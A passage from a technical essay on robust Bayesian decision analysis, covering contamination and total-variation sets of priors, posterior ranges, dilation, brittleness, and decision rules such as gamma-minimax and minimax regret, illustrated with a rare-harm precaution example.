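When the elicited probability is below the threshold, neither total variation nor contamination can give a break-even tolerance larger than the threshold, even if the expert says zero. If an analyst fixes the tolerance at 0.05, then no expert's answer can firmly support declining a precaution whose threshold is below 5%. This is a serious objection to using one standard tolerance for rare harms, because the result then depends on the tolerance and hardly at all on the expert. A density-ratio set avoids the problem.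 Raising a probability from 0.002% to 0.005% multiplies the odds by 2.5, about the same as raising it from 2% to 5%, so an analyst who trusts the expert to within a factor of two can decline in both cases.

Multiplying both losses by the same number, by contrast, changes only the regret. If the loss is 1,000 for the precaution and 20,000 for the harm, the threshold is still 5% and the break-even tolerance for the 2% prior is still 0.03, but the regret at a tolerance of 0.05 grows from 0.4 to 400.

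### When the loss has no upper limit

If D has no upper limit, the regret bound is infinite at any tolerance above zero. The break-even tolerance is then zero no matter how confident the expert is, so the analysis gives no guidance.

Kadane and Chuang (1978) proved a version of this result in *Stable Decision Problems*. They call a problem stable if the regret from acting on an approximate prior and loss shrinks to zero as the approximations improve. Squared-error loss is unstable with every prior when the unknown quantity can be any real number. To see why, suppose the elicited prior has mean 0, so the best estimate is 0, and move 0.001 of its probability to the value one million. The mean is now 1,000. Under squared error, the regret is the square of the estimate's distance from the mean, so an error of one part in a thousand produces a regret of one million. Reducing the error to one part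 in a million doesn't help if the stray value can be as large as a trillion.

Kadane and Chuang also proved that a bounded loss is stable with every prior if it varies continuously with the unknown quantity, uniformly over the actions. They need continuity because they count two priors as close when one shifts the other's probability only a short distance, and even a short shift can cross a jump in the loss. If closeness is measured by total variation instead, a bounded loss is enough, because the regret bound shrinks with δ.

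One remedy is therefore to cap the loss, though the choice of cap then largely determines how robust the decision looks. Watson and Holmes consider a cap reasonable in almost all applied problems, and suggest that in finance it could be as large as the GDP of the United States. A cap that large makes the bound finite but not very useful. With GDP at roughly $30 trillion, a decision with an expected advantage of $1 million could change if the prior were wrong by about one part in 30 million.

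The other remedy is to restrict the set. Requiring a single peak is not enough, because the contamination can still reach any distance. The bounded region that Chen and colleagues estimate from past data is enough, but their method can need a lot of data. With 1,000 observations set aside, it can certify with 95% confidence a region that holds all but about 4.3% of the probability. Reducing the remainder to 0.1% takes about 1.8 million observations. Someone who consulted an expert because data were scarce will not have that many, and will have to defend a cap or a boundary by argument.

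### What precision has been worth in practice

The expert's 2% is only three percentage points from the threshold, and many people doubt that anyone can judge probabilities so finely. Mark Lowenthal, in a textbook on intelligence work, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance beyond greater conviction. The difference affects a decision only if the threshold lies between them. It then matters whether people who say 7 in 10 rather than 6 in 10 are detecting a real difference in likelihood.

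Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments, which a US intelligence research agency sponsored. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers gave numerical probabilities for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bins, replaced every forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and measured how much accuracy fell. Two bins correspond to phrases such as "we judge", three to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to the verbal scales that US intelligence agencies use. The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 or 0),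 so a higher score is worse. The average increases were:

| Forecasters | 7 bins, official 2015 scale | 7 equal bins | 3 bins | 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (top 2% each year) | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their scores were already close to zero. Their median increases were 1.7%, 10.2%, 54.7% and 141.7%, still well above everyone else's. A one-hour training course and working in a team were both associated with finer useful distinctions, while education and numeracy made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for forecasting skill.

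For most forecasters, then, rounding to seven bins loses very little accuracy on average. But if the bins are equal, rounding turns the expert's 2% into 7.1%, which reverses the decision about the precaution. (The official scale has a narrower bottom bin, from 1% to 5%, so the 2% becomes 3% and the decision doesn't change.) The average loss can still be small because the Brier score covers many other decisions. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) restates an old result that the score is, up to a constant factor, the regret averaged evenly over every decision threshold from 0 to 100%. Rounding 2% to 7.1% changes the action only for people whose thresholds lie between those numbers, which is about one-twentieth of the scale, and it cannot affect the decisions that make up most of the average.

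Medical statisticians have criticized the Brier score for including thresholds that no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues respond with a version that averages over a chosen interval, such as 5% to 20%. They also show that the logarithmic score, another common measure, gives more weight to extreme thresholds, so a threshold of 5% counts about five times as much as one of 50%.

The forecasts most relevant to rare harms are those from 0 to 14%. When Friedman and colleagues replaced all of these with the midpoint, about 7%, the Brier score for forecasters as a whole worsened by 3.4% on average but improved by 0.5% on the median question. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors severely, rounding improved the median by 7.5%. Superforecasters lost accuracy on both measures, and their Brier scores worsened by a median of 32%. The forecasts were made an average of 76 days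 before the question closed, and precision may be harder to achieve over years. Even at short range, an ordinary forecaster's 2% seems to be little more informative than "probably under 14%", which doesn't settle whether to take the precaution.

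## What evidence does to a set of priors

Evidence may settle whether to take the precaution when an expert's estimate of 2% does not. An analyst with a set of priors updates each one separately by Bayes' theorem, which produces a set of posteriors. An event's posterior range runs from its lowest to its highest probability under these posteriors. One informative observation can move the whole range to one side of the decision threshold, but for some sets of priors, certain ranges stay wide even after a million observations.

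### Updating on a warning sign

Suppose a warning sign appears with probability 50% if the harm is coming and 10% if it is not. Seeing the sign multiplies the odds of harm by five, so a prior probability p becomes 5p/(1 + 4p), and the expert's 2% becomes 9.3%. At a tolerance of 0.05, the contamination range moves from between 1.9% and 6.9% to between 8.8% and 27%. The range is more than three times as wide, but the decision is now clear because every posterior is above the 5% threshold.

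If the sign does not appear, the odds are multiplied by five-ninths. The posterior probabilities then range from 1.1% to 4.0%, and declining the precaution is the better choice under all of them. So whether or not the sign appears, the decision about the precaution no longer depends on which prior the analyst uses, as it did before the observation.

Under total variation, the range of 0 to 7% becomes 0 to 27%. The lower end cannot move, because five times zero is still zero. Here is what happens if several such signs appear, each independent of the others given whether the harm is coming:

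| Warning signs seen | Contamination, ε = 0.05 | Total variation, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% to 6.9% | 0 to 7% |
| 1 | 8.8% to 27% | 0 to 27% |
| 2 | 33% to 65% | 0 to 65% |
| 3 | 71% to 90% | 0 to 90% |
| 5 | 98.4% to 99.6% | 0 to 99.6% |

The contamination range widens at first and then closes. The total-variation range only gets wider, because it always includes the view that the harm is impossible. An analyst who doesn't take that view seriously should remove it before updating. With a floor of 0.1% on the prior probability, five signs raise the lower end of the range to 76%.

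Continuous quantities have the same problem, where it is harder to notice. *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference* (2014) proves that, under standard conditions, inference is not robust over a total-variation ball around the prior, however small the ball. A narrow enough region around the true value has very little elicited probability, so even a small ball contains priors that give the region zero probability, and no amount of data can raise it. A contamination set contains no such priors, because every prior in it gives each region at least 1 − ε times the region's elicited probability.

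### The posterior range under contamination

For a single event, updating the two ends of the prior range gives the two ends of the posterior range. With more than two states, the analyst has to find the worst contamination for the data at hand. Let L(θ) be the likelihood, m its average under the elicited prior, and P0 the posterior probability of an event A under the elicited prior alone. Let a be the average of L under q that comes from states inside A, and b the part that comes from states outside it. The posterior probability of A under the mixed prior is then

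((1 − ε)mP0 + εa) / ((1 − ε)m + ε(a + b))

To make this as large as possible, set b to zero, because b appears only in the denominator. Raising a adds the same amount to the top and the bottom of a fraction that is at most 1, which increases it. So the worst q puts everything on the state inside A that makes the data most probable. Write r(A) for the largest likelihood in A divided by m, and w for ε/(1 − ε). Dividing the top and bottom by (1 − ε)m gives

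upper = (P0 + w r(A)) / (1 + w r(A))

The lowest probability comes from putting all of q on the best-fitting state outside A:

lower = P0 / (1 + w r(not A))

*Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (Al-Labadi and Evans, 2015) credits these formulas to a 1973 paper by Huber. For the warning sign, m is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.108, so r is 4.63 for harm and 0.93 for no harm. With w = 0.0526, the formulas give 27% and 8.8%, as before.

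The ratio r is large when some state explains the data much better than the elicited prior does on average. Al-Labadi and Evans call this prior-data conflict, and they find that inferences may not be robust when it occurs but are robust otherwise. Suppose θ has the normal prior with variance 2.19, the single measurement has error variance 1, and harm again happens exactly when θ exceeds 4.5. A measurement of 1 fits the prior well, and the probability of harm is then at most 0.02% at a tolerance of 0.05, so the decision to decline is secure. A measurement of 4.5 is about two and a half standard deviations from what the prior predicts. The elicited posterior probability of harm is then 4.4%, but at the same tolerance it can range from 1.4% to 71%.

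Berger and Berliner also studied posterior ranges under their restrictions on the shape of q. If q must be symmetric about 0 with a single peak there, the range after the measurement of 4.5 shrinks considerably, to between 3.4% and 18%, but whether to take the precaution still depends on the prior.

### When more data does not help

A large sample should make the choice of prior unimportant. Whether it does depends on what the analyst wants to know and on which contaminations the set allows. Gustafson and Wasserman (1995), in *Local Sensitivity Diagnostics for Bayesian Inference*, use an example with a standard normal prior for θ and n measurements, each with error variance 1. If the measurements average x̄, the largest value of r is

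r = √(n + 1) × exp(n x̄² / (2(n + 1)))

This grows with the square root of n. Suppose x̄ = 1, and consider the usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of x̄. Huber's lower formula, at a tolerance of 0.05, gives these results:

| Measurements | Lowest posterior probability, any q | Lowest, q with one peak, at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 42% | 94% |
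| 1,000,000 | 7% | 94% |

The worst q in the middle column is a spike just outside the interval. As data accumulate, they rule out more of the elicited prior, which spreads its probability over a wide region, but they never count heavily against a spike two standard errors from the average, so the spike's share of the posterior keeps growing. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) mention in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that Pericchi and Walley found this divergence in 1991.

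If q has a single peak at 0, its density falls steadily from there, so its density at 1 can be no more than about 1. Otherwise the probability between 0 and 1 would exceed 1. Because this rules out spikes, as data accumulate the influence of the contamination shrinks at the same rate as that of the elicited prior. Asking the expert for more quantiles does not by itself rule out spikes. If she says that a quarter of the probability lies above some value, that whole quarter could still be at one point.

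For most decisions, the results in the middle column are less serious than they look. The interval shrinks as the sample grows, so the spike stays close to the estimate. Any q can raise the posterior mean by at most about 0.04 with 100 measurements, 0.01 with 10,000 and 0.002 with a million. If the harm depends on whether θ exceeds a fixed level, enough data will settle whether it does under every prior in the set, unless the true value is exactly at that level. Arbitrary contamination mainly undermines statements about precision, such as how confident one should be in the third decimal place.

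In *Asymptotics of Some Local and Global Robustness Measures*, Sivaganesan (1996) derives how quickly the gap between the posterior mean and the best-fitting value shrinks under shape restrictions. If the densities of all allowed contaminations stay below a common limit, the largest gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. If their slopes also stay below a common limit, it shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, so a hundred times as much data reduces the bound on the gap by a factor of 100 instead of 10.

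### Choosing one prior after seeing the data

Berger and Berliner devote more of their paper to a different use of the contamination set. The analyst picks the prior in the set that makes the observed data most probable, then proceeds as an ordinary Bayesian instead of reporting a range. Statisticians call this type-II maximum likelihood. It uses maximum likelihood to choose a prior over states rather than a single state.

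With arbitrary q, the chosen contamination is a spike at the best-fitting value. The posterior is then a mixture of the elicited posterior and the spike, with weight wr/(1 + wr) on the spike. In the example with prior variance 2.19 and one measurement, a measurement of 1 gives the spike a weight of 10%, and the estimate rises only from 0.69 to 0.72. A measurement of 4.5 gives it a weight of 69%, and the estimate rises from 3.09 to 4.07, almost the same as the 4.09 from the Cauchy prior. For a measurement of 10, the spike has practically all the weight and the estimate is 10. The elicited prior therefore largely determines the estimate when it fits the data and has little influence when it does not, and the analyst never has to decide how heavy the prior's tails should be.

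The drawback is that the analyst uses the same data twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it. After a measurement of 4.5, the posterior probability that θ is exactly 4.5 is 69%, which is far too high after one measurement with a standard error of 1. Restricting q to symmetric contaminations with a single peak at 0 removes the spike at 4.5 and changes the estimate to 3.47. The chosen prior still depends on the data, so the posterior remains somewhat overconfident.

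The double use is easy to measure for a yes-or-no event. If the warning sign appears, the method selects the prior of 6.9%, and the posterior is 27%. Relative to the expert's 2%, the odds of harm have been multiplied by 18, although the evidence supports a factor of only five. If the sign does not appear, the method selects 1.9%, and the posterior is 1.1%. The method seems poor for decisions about a single rare harm. It makes more sense for estimating a quantity when the main worry is a surprising observation.

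### Measuring sensitivity to small errors

Posterior ranges can be hard to compute when a model has many parameters. A local sensitivity measure is a substitute that takes less computation. It is the rate at which a posterior quantity changes as the tolerance increases from zero. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman used a derivative of this kind in 1986, and Ruggeri and Wasserman studied it as a tool for robust analysis in 1993.

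The highest probability of an event rises with the tolerance at an initial rate of r(A)(1 − P0). After the warning sign this rate is 4.63 × 0.907, or 4.2, so a linear approximation adds about 4.2 percentage points to the highest probability of harm for each percentage point of tolerance. The approximation gives 13.5% at a tolerance of 0.01, where the exact figure is 13.3%. It gives 30% at 0.05, where the exact figure is 27%, and 93% at 0.20, where the exact figure is 58%. It is therefore accurate only for small tolerances, and experts' errors are often not small.

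Large samples cause a worse problem. Gustafson and Wasserman use total variation to measure how sensitive the whole posterior is to the most damaging contamination. This sensitivity equals the largest value of r, so it grows like √n, and like n^(k/2) in a model with k parameters. Taken at face value, this means the posterior depends more and more on the prior as data accumulate. The measure also has the same value for each parameter, even if the data determine one precisely and provide little information about another.

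The same thing happens to a lesser degree with the posterior mean. In the example with x̄ = 1, the local measure predicts that a tolerance of 0.05 can raise the mean by roughly 0.05, however many measurements there are. The true maximum increase falls from 0.04 to 0.002 as the sample grows from 100 to a million.

Excluding spikes does not solve the problem. Gustafson and Wasserman prove that the measure for the whole posterior grows at the same rate even if the set contains only priors whose density ratios to the elicited prior are close to 1. In their normal example, the sensitivity shrinks like 1/√n if the set is restricted to normal priors with the same variance as the elicited one but a different center. It is roughly the standard error divided by the prior's standard deviation, multiplied by a factor that grows with the conflict between prior and data. For the posterior mean, Sivaganesan's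 limits on densities and slopes also make the local measure shrink, at the same rates as the range. Ruggeri, in a published discussion of that paper, took this as evidence that the problem is in the set of priors and not in the idea of a local measure.

Local measures are more dependable for comparing parts of a prior. Moreno, Martinez and Cano (1996), in *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions*, give an example in which an expert has assigned probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% to low, middle and high values of θ. They use a normal prior that matches these probabilities, a tolerance of 0.2, and contaminations that keep the three probabilities fixed. After a measurement of 0, the posterior probability that θ is negative ranges over 21 percentage points. Doubt about the middle interval alone produces a range of 17 points, and doubt about either tail alone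 produces 3. The local measures, which are derivatives, are easier to compute than these ranges and give the same ranking, with 0.87 for the middle and 0.31 for each tail. Splitting the middle interval at 0, with 25% on each side, reduces the full range to 8.7 points. An analyst could therefore use the derivatives to decide what to ask the expert next.

According to *A computationally-tractable measure of global sensitivity for sampling-based Bayesian inference* (Odnoblyudova, Dellaporta and Briol, 2026), few practitioners compute full ranges because of the computation required. Many instead try a few alternative priors, which can easily miss the one that matters. Odnoblyudova and colleagues propose measuring how much the slope of the log posterior density changes, averaged over samples from the original posterior. When only the prior varies, the likelihood cancels from this difference, so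 the analyst can check many priors without recomputing the posterior for each one. The method compares priors within a family the analyst has chosen and does not search contaminations of every shape for the worst one.

### Dilation

All the examples so far treated the likelihood as known and only the prior as uncertain. If the expert's error may also affect the probability of the warning sign, the tolerance has to cover the joint distribution of harm and sign. At a tolerance of 0.05, the probability of harm after the sign then ranges from 6.2% to 39% under contamination, instead of 8.8% to 27%. Under total variation, a formula from Wasserman and Seidenfeld gives an upper limit of 56%, instead of 27%.

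Sets of joint distributions can also produce dilation, in which the range of probabilities for an event gets wider whatever the analyst observes. Seidenfeld and Wasserman published the first systematic study of it in 1993. The simplest case has two flips of a coin. Each flip is known to be fair, but nothing is known about whether one affects the other. Before the first flip, the probability of heads on the second is exactly 50%. After the first flip lands, whether heads or tails, the probability could be anything from 0 to 100%, since the second flip might always match the first or always differ from it.

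Dilation can upset a decision that looked secure. At a tolerance of 0.02, the whole range of 1.96% to 3.96% favors declining the precaution. Now someone flips a fair coin. The expert regards it as irrelevant to the harm, but the analyst applies the tolerance to her joint beliefs about both. One allowed contamination puts all its probability on "harm and heads". If the coin lands heads, half of the elicited probability drops out and the whole contamination remains, so the highest probability of harm is

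(0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02) / (0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02) = 5.8%

The lowest is 1.92%. A contamination on "harm and tails" gives the same range if the coin lands tails. Either way, the coin flip alone is enough for some priors in the set to favor the precaution.

This conflicts with Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good's result that a Bayesian with a single prior should never refuse free information before deciding. Wasserman and Seidenfeld mention that Weichselberger and Pöhlmann noticed dilation in an expert system and suggested not gathering the information. That seems hard to accept as general advice, since an analyst who refuses to look at the coin knows no more about the harm than one who looks.

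In a published reply to Wasserman and Seidenfeld, the statistician Constantinos Goutis argued that conditioning does not create the extra uncertainty, because the analyst already knew very little about how the two events were related. The probability of harm alone did not show this. Wasserman and Seidenfeld agreed, and described dilation as a way to detect hidden uncertainty. The remedy in the coin example is to use what the analyst knows about the coin. If every prior in the set treats the coin as independent of the harm, the range stays at 1.96% to 3.96%.

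Further questions can narrow the set until the dilation disappears if the expert could state her beliefs more exactly, but they will not help if she has no exact belief about how the two events are related. Dilation also depends on the shape of the set. Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that among the usual neighborhoods of a uniform distribution, only density-ratio sets are immune to dilation, whereas a contamination set around any continuous distribution on the real line allows it at every positive tolerance. They could not say how often dilation affects the events people care about.

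Dilation, in which the two ends of the range move in opposite directions, cannot occur for a yes-or-no harm with known likelihoods. The evidence multiplies the odds under every prior by the same factor, so both ends move in the same direction.

Many Bayesians defend subjective priors by pointing out that people with different priors come to agree as evidence accumulates. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, note Seidenfeld's objection that the short run is often of more interest than the limit. The objection applies here because someone deciding about a precaution may get only one or two observations before having to act.

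### The brittleness theorems

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) proves that arbitrarily small changes to a Bayesian model can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data, however much data there is. The result depends on which changes the paper allows.

In one version, the analyst keeps the same prior over θ but allows the distribution of the data for each θ to be any distribution within a small distance of the original. The distance is either total variation or the Prokhorov metric, which also counts two distributions as close if a small shift in the data values turns one into the other. In another version, the analyst specifies beliefs about a finite number of moments of the data's distribution (its mean, its mean square and so on) and admits every prior that agrees with them. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in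 a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2018) considers estimating the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. However many moments the analyst specifies, and however large the sample, the posterior estimate of the mean can be anything from 0 to 1 if the measurements are precise enough.

A single measurement of 0.5 illustrates the mechanism. Under the original model, the posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5. The altered model is identical except in a narrow gap around 0.5, where it multiplies the density by one billionth for every θ below 0.999. Narrowing the gap makes the total-variation distance between the models as small as one likes. But because the measurement fell in the gap, it is overwhelming evidence under the altered model that θ is above 0.999, and the estimate moves close to 1.

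Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, object that nobody would propose such a model. In their example, four measurements of 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40 come from a distribution with θ = 0.30, and the ordinary posterior mean is 0.26. To push the estimate close to 1, one cuts notches in the distribution at exactly those four values for every θ up to 0.99. If θ were 0.99, the chance of four measurements of 0.40 or less would be about 10⁻³⁸, but the notches have ruled out the smaller values of θ. The notches can be placed only after seeing the data, and by then nobody would believe in them.

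Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst prior depends on the data in every robust analysis. This includes Huber's formula, which puts the worst q on the best-fitting state. They argue that if dependence on the data disqualifies a prior, it also disqualifies robust Bayesian analysis. They also argue that a rule against depending "too much" on the data is circular, because it dismisses the method whenever the method finds brittleness. They see a trade-off between robustness and learning. If the data are equally probable under every model, the posterior cannot be brittle, but it also equals the prior. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi and Scovel (2015) describe the worst priors as directions in which updating is unstable, not isolated oddities, and regard brittleness as an extreme form of dilation.

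The reply answers the complaint about data dependence but not the one about plausibility. Berger and Berliner restricted the shape of q to exclude shapes nobody believes in, and an analyst can reject notched models for the same reason. Evans, in *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*, makes a similar criticism of a companion paper by Owhadi and Scovel: if the set of priors is too large, answers that cover every possibility are no surprise, and the result has little impact without a reason to use that particular set.

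Evans adds that real measurements have limited precision and can take only finitely many values. Owhadi and colleagues themselves say that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, as it is for a warning sign that either appears or does not. Less precise measurements also need wider notches. If Wallstrom and Higdon's four measurements were rounded to two decimal places, each notch would have to be 0.01 wide, and together they would remove about 10% of the probability at θ = 0.30, which is a large change to the model. At six decimal places they would remove only about 0.001%. With two decimal places there are only about a hundred possible values, so a large sample would include most of the likely ones. Cutting a notch at each would remove nearly the whole distribution.

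## Rules for choosing when the priors disagree

Checking for the warning sign settles whether to take the precaution, whatever the result. At a tolerance of 0.05, someone who has to decide before checking still faces a range of 1.9% to 6.9%, which includes the 5% threshold. Taking the precaution minimizes expected loss under some priors in the set, and declining it does under others, so minimizing expected loss no longer gives a single answer. The gamma-minimax and minimax regret rules pick an action by its worst case. E-admissibility and maximality only exclude some actions and leave the choice among the rest open.

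### Four rules applied to the 2%

Gamma-minimax selects the action whose largest expected loss over the set of priors is smallest. (Gamma, Γ, is the usual symbol for such a set.) Declining has an expected loss of up to 20 × 6.9% = 1.38, and the precaution has a loss of 1 under every prior, so gamma-minimax selects the precaution. The rule is attractive because it guarantees an expected loss of at most 1, whichever prior in the set is right.

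Minimax regret, which Savage suggested in 1954, selects the action with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an action is than the best one available. At 6.9%, declining has an expected loss 0.38 higher than the precaution's. At 1.9%, the precaution's loss is 0.62 higher than the expected loss of declining. Declining has the smaller maximum, so the rule selects it. The rule is meant to avoid large mistakes, so it doesn't count losses that no available action could have prevented.

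When there are two actions and the range includes the threshold, minimax regret always picks the action that is best at the midpoint of the range. Here the midpoint is 4.4%, which is also the plain Bayesian answer when q is 50%. Minimax regret switches to the precaution once the tolerance exceeds 0.0625, while gamma-minimax switches at the break-even tolerance of 0.031.

E-admissibility, which goes back to Good and the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits any action that is best under at least one prior in the set. Maximality, which Peter Walley developed, permits any action that no single rival beats under every prior. Both rules permit both actions here. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, notes that they always agree when there are only two actions. The rules are appealing because they do not choose between actions when the set of priors gives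 no reason to.

| Rule | Before looking (1.9% to 6.9%) | Sign seen (8.8% to 27%) | No sign (1.1% to 4.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-minimax | Take | Take | Decline |
| Minimax regret | Decline | Take | Decline |
| E-admissibility | Either | Take | Decline |
| Maximality | Either | Take | Decline |

When one action is best under every prior, all four rules choose it, so the choice of rule matters only when the range includes the threshold.

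### What a third action changes

E-admissibility and maximality can differ when there are three or more actions. In an example from Troffaes, a coin lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%. Three of the options are a tails bet that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, a two-way bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a sure payment of 2.35. The tails bet is best if the probability of heads is below 40%, and the two-way bet is best above that. The sure payment is never best, so E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality permits it because it beats the two-way bet when the probability of heads is below 35% and the tails bet when it is above about 41%.

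Among these three options, gamma-minimax and minimax regret both choose the sure payment. This looks like a mistake, because choosing the tails bet with probability 20% and the two-way bet with probability 80% gives an expected gain of 2.40, however biased the coin is. Troffaes counts this in favor of E-admissibility, since no random choice among other actions can beat an E-admissible action under every prior. If the agent may choose at random, the two permissive rules agree again.

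Minimax regret also has a problem, which is that adding an option can change which action is optimal even when the new option is not chosen. Suppose an insurer offers a policy, as an alternative to the precaution, that costs 2 and pays 40 if the harm happens. Its expected loss is 2 − 20p, or 0.62 at a probability of 6.9%. The largest regret from declining rises from 0.38 to 0.76, because the policy is now the best action at 6.9%. The precaution's largest regret is still 0.62, and the policy's is 1.24. The precaution is therefore now optimal under minimax regret, whereas declining was optimal before the offer. Gamma-minimax avoids this problem because an action's largest expected loss does not depend on which other actions are available.

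### Gamma-minimax as a compromise

If the class of priors contains every mixture that puts weight 1 − ε on the elicited prior and ε on an arbitrary distribution q, gamma-minimax minimizes (1 − ε)E0[L] + ε max L, a weighted average of the expected loss under the elicited prior and the worst possible loss.

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The Use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, propose a similar compromise. They start from Wald's minimax rule but allow the worst-case expected loss to exceed its minimum by a chosen amount. Among the procedures within this cap, they pick the one with the smallest expected loss under a guessed prior.

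The two compromises are closely related. If an action has the smallest weighted average, any rival with a lower expected loss under the elicited prior must have a higher worst loss, since otherwise the rival's weighted average would be lower. The action is therefore also Hodges and Lehmann's choice when the cap equals its worst loss. If random choices count as actions, the converse also holds, and each cap corresponds to some value of ε.

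The partial precaution described earlier, which costs 0.3 and reduces the loss from the harm to 8, shows the compromise at work:

| Action | Expected loss at 2% | Worst loss | Weighted average, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0.40 | 20 | 1.38 |
| Partial precaution | 0.46 | 8.3 | 0.85 |
| Full precaution | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Plain Bayes leads to no precaution, Wald's rule to the full precaution, and gamma-minimax to the partial one. Hodges and Lehmann's rule also leads to the partial precaution for any cap on the worst loss from 8.3 up to 20. Koenker and Gu (2026) apply the approach in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes* to remove noise from many measurements at once.

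Watson and Holmes criticized Wald's rule as pessimistic. A critic can say the same of gamma-minimax, which evaluates each action under the prior that makes it look worst, although nothing the expert said suggests that this prior is right. The weighted average helps to answer this criticism, because under contamination the elicited prior keeps 95% of the weight and the analyst decides how much pessimism to add by choosing ε.

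This reply is fair when the stakes are moderate but weak when they are very large. In the earlier example, where the harm costs 20,000 and the expert gives it a probability of 0.002%, a decision maker with a tolerance of 0.05 would pay up to 1,000 to prevent it under gamma-minimax and up to 500 under minimax regret. The contamination set is the main reason these amounts are so high. If the analyst instead allows the odds to be wrong by a factor of ten, the decision maker would pay at most 4 under gamma-minimax.

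### The axioms behind gamma-minimax

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derived gamma-minimax from axioms, as Savage had done for expected utility. They work with gains, so their rule maximizes the smallest expected utility over the set of priors. Their axioms concern a person's preferences among acts, which assign a lottery over outcomes to each state of the world. Several of the axioms are standard. The person can compare any two acts, her preferences are transitive and continuous, and if one act is at least as good as another in every state, she ranks it at least as high.

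Gilboa and Schmeidler's main change is to weaken the independence axiom. Under the usual axiom, a decision maker who prefers one act to another still does after mixing both with any third act in the same proportions. Their version, certainty-independence, requires this only when the third act gives the same lottery in every state. They also add uncertainty aversion, meaning that a decision maker who is indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as much as either.

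Suppose a decision maker is indifferent between betting on red and betting on blue in an Ellsberg urn with unknown proportions of the two colors. If she tosses a fair coin to decide which color to bet on, she has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The independence axiom requires her to be indifferent between this mixture and either bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow her to prefer the mixture because it hedges against the unknown proportions.

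Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a decision maker's preferences satisfy their axioms exactly when she ranks acts by smallest expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors, for some utility function. The set is unique unless she is indifferent among all acts.

The theorem offers limited support for taking the precaution. It derives the set from a person's preferences, so it cannot show that an analyst should use the contamination set at a tolerance of 0.05. A plain Bayesian, whose set contains one prior, also satisfies every axiom, so the axioms allow hedging against an uncertain prior but do not require it.

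### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* that there is no good rule for choosing with a set of priors. He imagines an agent who is offered two bets in quick succession. The dry bet wins $15 if it stays dry tomorrow and loses $10 if it rains. The rain bet wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5. The agent knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about money, and will not change her opinion about the weather between them. Her set of priors includes every probability of rain from 10% to 80%.

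An agent with a single prior accepts at least one bet, because the dry bet is favorable when the probability of rain is below 60% and the rain bet is favorable when it is above 40%. An agent who applies gamma-minimax to each bet separately rejects both, because her expected loss could be as high as $5 on one and $7.50 on the other. E-admissibility and maximality permit rejecting both.

Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent would not reject both bets, because accepting both is better whether or not it rains. He also requires a rule to leave some single bets optional, since vague evidence was the reason for using a range. Minimax regret meets the first requirement by accepting both bets but fails the second. Like the "midpoint rule" that Elga discusses, it sets the value of a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, so the agent might as well have a single probability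 of 45%.

Elga then considers two rules that connect the choices. Under the first, rejecting the dry bet narrows her probability of rain to between 60% and 80%, so she then accepts the rain bet. But this changes her opinion about the weather without new evidence. Under the second, rejecting the dry bet commits her to accepting the rain bet. She must then accept a bet that she could have refused if it had been the only offer, although the money at stake is the same. Elga concludes that perfect rationality requires exact probabilities.

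Critics have attacked several of these steps. According to Elga, Levi accepted that a rational agent may reject both bets, because she need not use the same prior for two separate decisions. Defenders of "resolute choice" hold that she can have reason to follow a plan even when it no longer serves her current wishes, because people who keep to their plans do better overall. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires. In *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, Lennertz develops Sarah Moss's suggestion that an agent can identify with one precise probability when she acts.

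Elga includes Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule among those that permit rejecting both bets, but an agent who follows it can avoid this by looking ahead, without changing her opinions or committing to a plan. If she has accepted the dry bet, she will accept the rain bet too, because adding it gives her a certain $5, while refusing it leaves her with a possible expected loss of $5. If she has rejected the dry bet, she will also reject the rain bet and gain nothing. She foresees that accepting the dry bet leads to the $5, so she accepts both.

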